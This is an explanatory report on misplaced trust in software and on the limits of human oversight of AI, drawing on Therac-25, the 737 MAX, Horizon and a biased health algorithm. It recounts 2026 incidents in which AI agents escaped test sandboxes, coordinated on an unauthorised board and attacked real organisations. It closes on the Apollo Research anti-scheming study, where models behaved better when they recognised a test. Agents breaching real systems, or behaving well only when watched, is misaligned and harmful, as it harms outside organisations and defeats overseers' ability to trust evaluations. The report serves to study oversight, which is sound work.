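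The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Operators often saw such messages, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient felt something like an electric shock, but the intercom was broken and the camera was unplugged, so the operator could not hear or see this. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. Three weeks later it overdosed a second patient there. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found the cause themselves by entering the prescription repeatedly until they were fast enough to trigger the message.

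AECL had so much confidence in the software that its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

The fault was that two parts of the program shared data without proper coordination, and a competent reviewer looking for that kind of mistake had a fair chance of finding it in the code. But a different fault caused a patient's overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the program skipped a safety check. A reviewer would have had to find both faults, while an interlock only had to detect that the machine's parts were in the wrong place.

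The older Therac-20 provides something close to a controlled comparison. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. This protection may be harder to find today. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective 30 years after the accidents, observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An analyst who sees "hardware backup" on a diagram should therefore check whether the backup itself depends on software.

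### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots struggled to raise it. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) blames business pressure for Boeing's suppression of many safety activities around MCAS. Boeing told regulators that the system's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of safety. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. For example, unlike the tanker's version, it did not compare two sensors. Nobody explained the differences to pilots.

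The pilots were the last people who could catch a failure, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual and assumed they would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee also found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the aircraft would be vulnerable if a single sensor failed.

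Reading the code would have added little to that engineer's question, because the program did what its specification required and the design documents showed that it used one sensor. Boeing still had to change the code to fix the flaw, and the new software compares both sensors.

### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran them. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to Law Gazette. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that some went to prison or lost all their money, and some took their own lives. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business,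 Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The Post Office and the courts trusted the computer's figure for how much money a branch should have. Unlike the overdose in Tyler, this failure was obvious to the people it harmed. Subpostmasters could see at the end of the week that the figure did not match the cash, but they could seldom prove which was wrong.

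The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley that used Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. When discrepancies began to appear, he made up small losses with his own money. When the losses grew too large, the helpline advised him to roll them over to the next week, and each time he did, the total increased. Auditors found a £10,000 loss in 1996. A court convicted him of theft in 1998. He spent four months in prison and then repaid the £10,000 in instalments.

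Aujla was in much the same position as the voters in Sarasota who thought the touch screen had lost their choice, because the only detailed record came from the system he suspected. He needed an independent record of each transaction, access to the program, or at least someone in authority willing to consider that the system might be wrong.

Technical scrutiny did find faults in the software. In 1997 a computing consultancy wrote a report on Capture for the solicitors of another subpostmaster, Patricia Owen. The report identified several faults that users would not necessarily notice, but a court still convicted her. The commission referred her case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. Fujitsu had kept its own records of known errors in Horizon, and the High Court drew heavily on them in 2019 when it found that earlier versions had not been robust. The people who could have corrected the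 failure already had much of the evidence, so better inspection of the code would not have been enough.

### The presumption that a computer works

A change in the law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer evidence from criminal trials unless the side relying on it could show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office was among those who wanted this changed, because a prosecution could fail on what it saw as a technical requirement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament later repealed the section.

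Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing why the computer might have been wrong, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains. But the organisation that runs the computer usually holds the evidence needed to do this, and in the subpostmasters' cases that organisation was also the prosecutor.

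The government asked for evidence on changing the rule, and that exercise closed in April 2025. In February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed that prosecutors should have to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable, as Parallel Parliament records. She had a narrower version ready by 10 March. The text in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

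- nobody challenges it
- the court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable

This would have avoided a full technical inquiry into every breathalyser and till receipt. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India all place stricter conditions on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, a problem that abolition alone might not solve.

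Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place.

According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked. Members approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. But the committee had described the aim on its agenda as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is much more modest than abolishing the presumption.

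The draft changes concerned Part 20 of the rules, which covers hearsay. The next set, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect on 5 October 2026 and does not amend that part. The presumption still stands more than two years after the public outcry over Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions revelations that the courts service had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

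### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as more time with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used product using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

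The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for the programme. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 3% threshold, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

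The cause was that the developers wanted to find patients with the greatest medical needs but trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Cost may have seemed a sensible substitute because sicker people generally need more expensive care and insurers have good records of costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to it. The model therefore learned to predict lower costs for them.

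A hospital that checked the scores against later costs would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. To notice the problem, it would have had to compare the scores with patients' health, separately for each group. Hospitals had the records to do this. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it.

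A one-line description of the model's target, "predicts cost", would have been a better clue to this than the model's parameters. The model did not use race as an input, and its weights would mainly have shown how it predicted costs.

The repair required a different model, and Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on one that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced their measure of bias by 84%. That measure was how much more chronic illness Black patients had than white patients with the same score. This is stronger evidence than most accident investigations can produce, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

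### Test environments in 2026

AI companies test their agents' cybersecurity skills by asking them to break into computers. The companies are supposed to run these tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. In July 2026, during one such test, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The research organisation METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trusted that the test was isolated. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

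On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The company had trusted the settings of its tests, and the failure lasted for months.

An engineer could have found the misconfigured test by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox or by checking its outgoing traffic, but not by studying the model's weights. Both checks work for any model and take little effort compared with research on a large model's internals.

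A leaky sandbox explains how the agents could get out, but not why they attacked anyone. To find out why, METR studied the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would do little to prevent another attack by agents with that motive.

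Investigators learned things from the agents' written reasoning that they could not have learned from network logs alone. But that reasoning is part of the model's output, so reading it is not the same as examining the learned parameters, and it may give an incomplete or misleading account of what caused the agents' actions.

### Recurring causes inside organisations

Kroll and colleagues try to explain why organisations keep trusting things they should have checked. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from accidents in several industries:

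| Lesson | What happens | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | People underestimate a risk because the information is scattered or rests on bad assumptions | Challenger space shuttle |
| Incentives | Growth and profit outweigh safety | Boeing 737 MAX |
| Permanent rush | Managers recover lost time by cutting safety work | Chernobyl |
| No bad news | Employees hide problems or managers ignore them | Silicon Valley Bank |
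| Safe components do not make a safe system | Parts that work correctly interact in a harmful way | Chernobyl |
| Kick the can | Designers leave the hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame | Uber's self-driving car |

The bank's risk department did notice the problem. It ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would badly damage the value of the bank's bonds, and it responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

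Horizon is not among their examples, but it fits two of the lessons because the Post Office treated reports of faulty software as bad news and blamed the subpostmasters who had to use it. In the Uber case, blame also fell on the nearest person. In 2018 one of the company's test cars struck and killed a woman with a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her properly, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the larger system. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but the company had designed a job that required staying alert for hours while doing almost nothing.

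These lessons can help an analyst find more points of trust. On the invented hospital ward, an analyst could ask what happens to a nurse who reports that the risk score is wrong, and whether anyone would postpone an update because of her report. If nobody would, the hospital is relying on the vendor more than its diagram shows.

Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of simple remedies, including those popular in their own field. An organisation can appoint an official critic, but they cite experiments in which dissent had limited effects when it was not authentic or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. Engineers warned about launching Challenger in the cold, and managers overruled them. Documentation can support an investigation, but a company can also produce it just to follow procedure. They conclude that a critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some real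 influence over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues find a more promising example in how large technology companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, the budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes. Once failures have used up the budget, engineers can delay the launch of new features without having to argue for it again. Managers can usually override this, but they face some consequences for doing so. Error budgets work partly because outages lose the company money, which isn't true of harm to a patient or a subpostmaster. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

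### How much can accidents prove?

An accident is good evidence that harm can happen in a particular way. The 737 MAX crashes are enough to refute the claim that software is safe if it meets its specification. But we can't infer from them how often accidents happen this way, or how often inspecting the software would have prevented one.

Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told only some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the ending considered it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it.

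To accident investigators looking back after two crashes, the Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor looks like an obvious warning. In 2015 it was one of a great many questions about a new aircraft, and most of the others did not lead to a disaster. Kroll and colleagues say that the risks behind famous disasters were well known beforehand, but also that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both may be true if different people knew different things. In that case, it is difficult to recognise the important warning among the others, and a list of past accidents is of limited help.

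Hindsight also makes a fault seem easier to find by reading the code. Someone who knows about the eight seconds in Tyler can go straight to the relevant part of the program. A reviewer in 1984 would have had to search all of it without knowing what to look for, or whether there was anything to find. The same applies to system-level checks. We can easily say now that Boeing should have tested how pilots react to a faulty sensor, or that OpenAI should have watched its outgoing traffic, because we know which checks would have mattered.

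Studying only accidents can also make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are always in a rush, and 5 of the 100 have a serious accident, including 4 rushed companies. A researcher who studies only the accidents will find that 80% of them involved rushing. But 4 of the 80 rushed companies had an accident, and so did 1 of the other 20, so the rate was 5% in both groups. Rushing made no difference in this example, but the researcher could learn that only by also counting the companies that had no accident.

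Kroll and colleagues mostly do not make such comparisons. The closest they come is their account of SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that checks the quality of work on submarine hulls. They say that the USS *Scorpion* is the only vessel covered by the programme to be lost since it began, and that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. The case is suggestive, but it is a single loss, and experts still disagree about its cause. The lessons Kroll and colleagues draw are best treated as hypotheses about what to check rather than measured causes of accidents.

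Famous cases can also mislead in the other direction. Leveson and Turner describe the Therac-25 as fairly unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as failing to plan for a particular situation. Someone who knew only the Therac-25 would overestimate how often reading the code would help.

But studies of accidents also miss the successes of code review. If a programmer reads another's work and finds a dangerous mistake, there is no accident to write a paper about. The mistakes that cause accidents are the ones that survived whatever review took place, so more review often looks useless against them. The successes of interlocks, alarms and alert nurses also leave few records. We therefore can't tell from a collection of disasters which of these safeguards prevents the most harm.

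The evidence is also uneven. No official body investigated the Therac-25, and Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists on how AECL developed the software and managed its quality. We know about the faults in Horizon largely because subpostmasters spent years in court. Some of the 2026 incidents became public because the companies chose to disclose them, and a company that disclosed nothing would look safer. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to one product, and their numbers may not hold for others.

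Recording near misses would help with several of these problems, because near misses are more common than accidents and show where a safeguard worked. Kroll and colleagues recommend treating them as information about the system, and point to aviation and medicine, where people can report hazards with some protection from punishment.

Blown fuses were evidence of a fault in the Therac software. After news of the Tyler accidents spread, a physicist in Chicago realised that his Therac-20 tended to blow fuses when a new class of students started using it. The students made unusual mistakes at the keyboard, and some of these triggered the same software fault as at Tyler. The interlocks stopped the beam and protected everyone. Until the physicist noticed the pattern, the staff had replaced the fuses and carried on.

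## Can human overseers carry the trust placed in them?

Many of the safeguards described so far depend in the end on a person. A physician had to question the sepsis alarm, pilots had to overrule MCAS, and Uber's safety driver had to watch the road. Human oversight of AI is a person's duty and power to check, correct or stop the system. An analyst who writes "a nurse reviews the score" on a diagram has moved some of the trust from the software to the nurse, and still has to find out how often the nurse would catch a mistake.

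### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well a task was done by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as an overseer does.

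To compare very different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that a typical person with AI would beat about 74% of people working without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the size of the loss depended on the task:

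| Tasks | Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Tasks that people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Tasks that the AI did better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and choosing is probably real. The evidence is much stronger for the gain where people were better than the AI.

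One study in the collection used the same design for several tasks, and in two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have rejected at least four of the AI's correct answers per 100 reviews. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 birds.

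Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers add the most on tasks they do better than the software. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often buy software for tasks where they expect it to outperform people.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in its studies from 2022 and 2023, so the losses might have been disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

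Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results include the comparison with AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that better models have removed it.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which a language model scored higher alone than physicians who could use it. Researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose. Those with the model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases favour the model because they leave out anything a doctor would notice only at the bedside.

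Average accuracy also doesn't show whether oversight is worthwhile. A doctor who wrongly overrules ten pieces of minor advice and stops one fatal dose lowers the average, but the hospital is better off with her. To judge an overseer, we need to know what she does when the software is seriously wrong.

### Following bad advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. The physician who took a silent sepsis alarm to mean that the infant was well made an error of omission.

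*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

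| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures may not apply to a real clinic, where the software and its error rate would differ.

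Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a similar test with a language model. The 44 physicians who took part had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, which was free of errors for one group and contained serious planted errors for the other. About 70% consulted it, and NEJM Clinician reports that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the gap at 14 percentage points but wrongly presents it as the effect of using AI, when both groups had AI advice. The trial shows that flawed AI advice can mislead physicians even after a course on AI. Whether physicians without the course would have done worse is unknown, because everyone in the trial took it.

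Other studies find less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. But the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so we can't tell from the 7% how often experts gave in to wrong advice.

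*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that physicians were not simply copying the assessment, which is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show how they would have responded if the chatbot had made a dangerous mistake.

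### Rare errors, little time and fluent answers

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), human labellers missed a larger share of their targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, when a tenth of the cases were targets, they missed more than half of the targets. They were labelling data rather than supervising an AI, but the tasks are similar, and a good model may make serious mistakes in far fewer than one in ten cases.

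Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose each of five people independently misses 55% of the errors, and the organisation acts only if a majority raises a concern. The group will then miss 59% of the errors, which is worse than one person would do. If a single concern stops the process, the group will miss only 5%. But if each person also wrongly objects to 10% of good outputs, at least one of the five will object to 41% of them, and the organisation may soon be tempted to bring back the majority rule.

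Lack of time is a more obvious problem, though the evidence on it is mixed. In the tumour study, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as experts without it. Their errors seemed to be larger, but the study had too little data to test whether that difference was real.

Fluent writing could make oversight harder because a confident answer may seem better founded than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. There is better evidence that people miss mistakes in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was either correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that didn't show. They often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

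*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested whether a better interface would help people check an agent that uses a computer. With the usual long list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, people found errors faster and became more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that surveyed its staff about the new interface would probably conclude that oversight had improved.

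### Does it help to show people how a model works?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an older set of experiments, tested the popular remedy of letting people see how a model works. In the experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model, a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some saw the formula and its prediction, while others saw only the prediction, which was the same for both groups.

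The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

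Two further experiments suggest that the formula's extra detail had probably distracted people from noticing when an apartment was unusual. When people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, those who later saw the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. When the screen flagged an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

This is evidence against showing users how the software works so that they can catch its errors while using it. It is much weaker evidence about an expert who has a week to examine a model before anyone uses it, because the participants had to understand the model and price an apartment at the same time. The expert could read the same formula, notice the large amount it adds for each bathroom, and look for apartments where it would give an absurd price.

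Explanations can still be useful to an overseer if they make the output easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Links from a medical summary to the original notes would meet that condition, but a list of the model's 40 most important parameters would not.

### When there is more to review than people can read

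Experiments usually give people a manageable number of cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened at a software company when the number kept growing. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the product.

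The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

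| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the first row understates the increase in those with no human review. For every 100 pull requests before, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99 (32% of 310), about nine times as many.

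The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code.

The merge rate is weak evidence of the quality of review, because a reviewer who approves everything will keep it high. The other two measures are better evidence, and they suggest that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But a developer undoes a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so a flaw that quietly exposes customer data may not show up in these figures for years. He and colleagues warn that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

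The flat rates fit several explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught the defects people used to catch. Human review may never have caught many defects, so having less of it made little difference. Or defects may be building up undetected. To tell these explanations apart, the company could plant known defects in a sample of changes and count how many each kind of reviewer finds.

AI-written code at the company received about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than other changes by the same author in the same month, so people were not simply approving it without scrutiny. Review became thinner for human-written code too, because all code was in the same queue.

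That evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and strong encouragement to use them. Evidence from elsewhere is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a comment.

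### Responsibility without control

Governments often require human oversight without evidence that it will work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them, so relying on them to catch errors creates a "false sense of security". Agencies then adopt faulty algorithms because the oversight makes them seem acceptable, and the algorithms' own problems get less attention.

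Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that people decide better with the algorithm than without it. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could go ahead. Green does not recommend letting algorithms decide alone, even though he claims that people can't oversee them. That claim is a little too general, since people corrected most of the AI's mistakes about birds, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. An agency could present the required evidence in a case like the birds but not in one like the hotel reviews.

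*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to the overseer after an accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The automatic system received information about the water level in the steam generators, but the control room had no direct display of it. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps.

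Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made it worse. But designers had left them without the information they needed, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that set off the accident. The operators took most of the blame even though they had only limited control over the plant.

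Together, the two critiques suggest that an organisation can benefit from an overseer who never catches anything. Her presence makes the system easier to approve beforehand and gives the organisation someone to blame afterwards. The organisation therefore has little reason of its own to find out whether she can do the job.

### What an overseer needs

Overseers need enough time to review what they approve. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and about 70,000 messages and files were behind it. One person spending ten seconds on each would have needed about 194 hours to read them. Checking only the finished work would be quicker, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents as they work. Few organisations can supervise everything this way. One approach, suggested by He and colleagues,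 is to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A company that does this will at least know which changes nobody has reviewed.

An overseer also needs the authority to act on what she finds, which the Challenger engineers lacked. The case for this comes mainly from accidents like that one. With AI agents, the options on an overseer's screen can limit her authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be doing so out of fatigue rather than agreement. It recommends that tools show which actions are reversible and let people rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, a developer who stops an agent from deleting a folder may have to refuse again when it tries to empty the folder one file at a time.

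An overseer with time and authority still can't correct the software if everything she knows comes from it. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, needed a direct reading of the water level and didn't have one. A nurse can examine the patient before she looks at the score, just as some participants priced the apartments before they saw the AI's estimate. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Deciding first doesn't eliminate the problem, since the tumour experts made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements.

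Other software can provide a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up trial by the team that tested physicians with flawed advice, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three models from other companies or model families rated the advice. That group scored significantly higher. We can't tell which of the two additions helped, and the traffic light wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

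Finally, an overseer needs to learn when she has been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants the correct answers as they went along. People who had explanations from the AI but no such feedback did worse than the better of person or AI alone (g = −0.31). People who had both tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that figure on its own could be due to chance. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that would settle this.

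Ordinary experience may not give overseers the right feedback. The first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, which gave them good reason to trust the next 40. On a ward, if a model makes one serious mistake in 1,000 scores and a nurse checks 20 scores a shift, she will meet a mistake about once in 50 shifts. If she misses it, she may never find out.

The hospital can give her more practice by planting mistakes in fictional records and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. This also makes mistakes less rare, which should help her notice the real ones. The results also let the hospital estimate what share of mistakes she catches. If she catches 8 of 20 planted mistakes, her true rate is probably somewhere between 20% and 65%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the hospital can't count on her to catch nearly all of them. It can then give her fewer scores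 to check or a second source of information, and repeat the test before it relies on her again.

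## When must scrutiny go inside the model?

The hospital's planted mistakes are a fair test of the nurse only if she can't tell the fictional records from real ones. If she can, she may take extra care over them, and the hospital will overestimate how many mistakes she catches on an ordinary shift. Tests of AI models have the same weakness, which matters because the case for starting with the whole system relies on evidence from outside the model. If a model behaves well whenever its inputs look like a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

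Here, a model "recognises" a test if its outputs or internals represent the situation as a test, whether or not it is aware in any richer sense.

### Tests that a model can recognise

In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers working with OpenAI tried to train its o3 and o4-mini models not to scheme. They then ran 26 evaluations that put the models in artificial situations where a covert action, such as lying or sabotaging work, would help achieve a goal. The training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

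The training could have produced these figures by removing the models' tendency to act covertly, or by teaching them to behave well when a situation looks like a test. After the training, the models more often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them, rising from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less likely.

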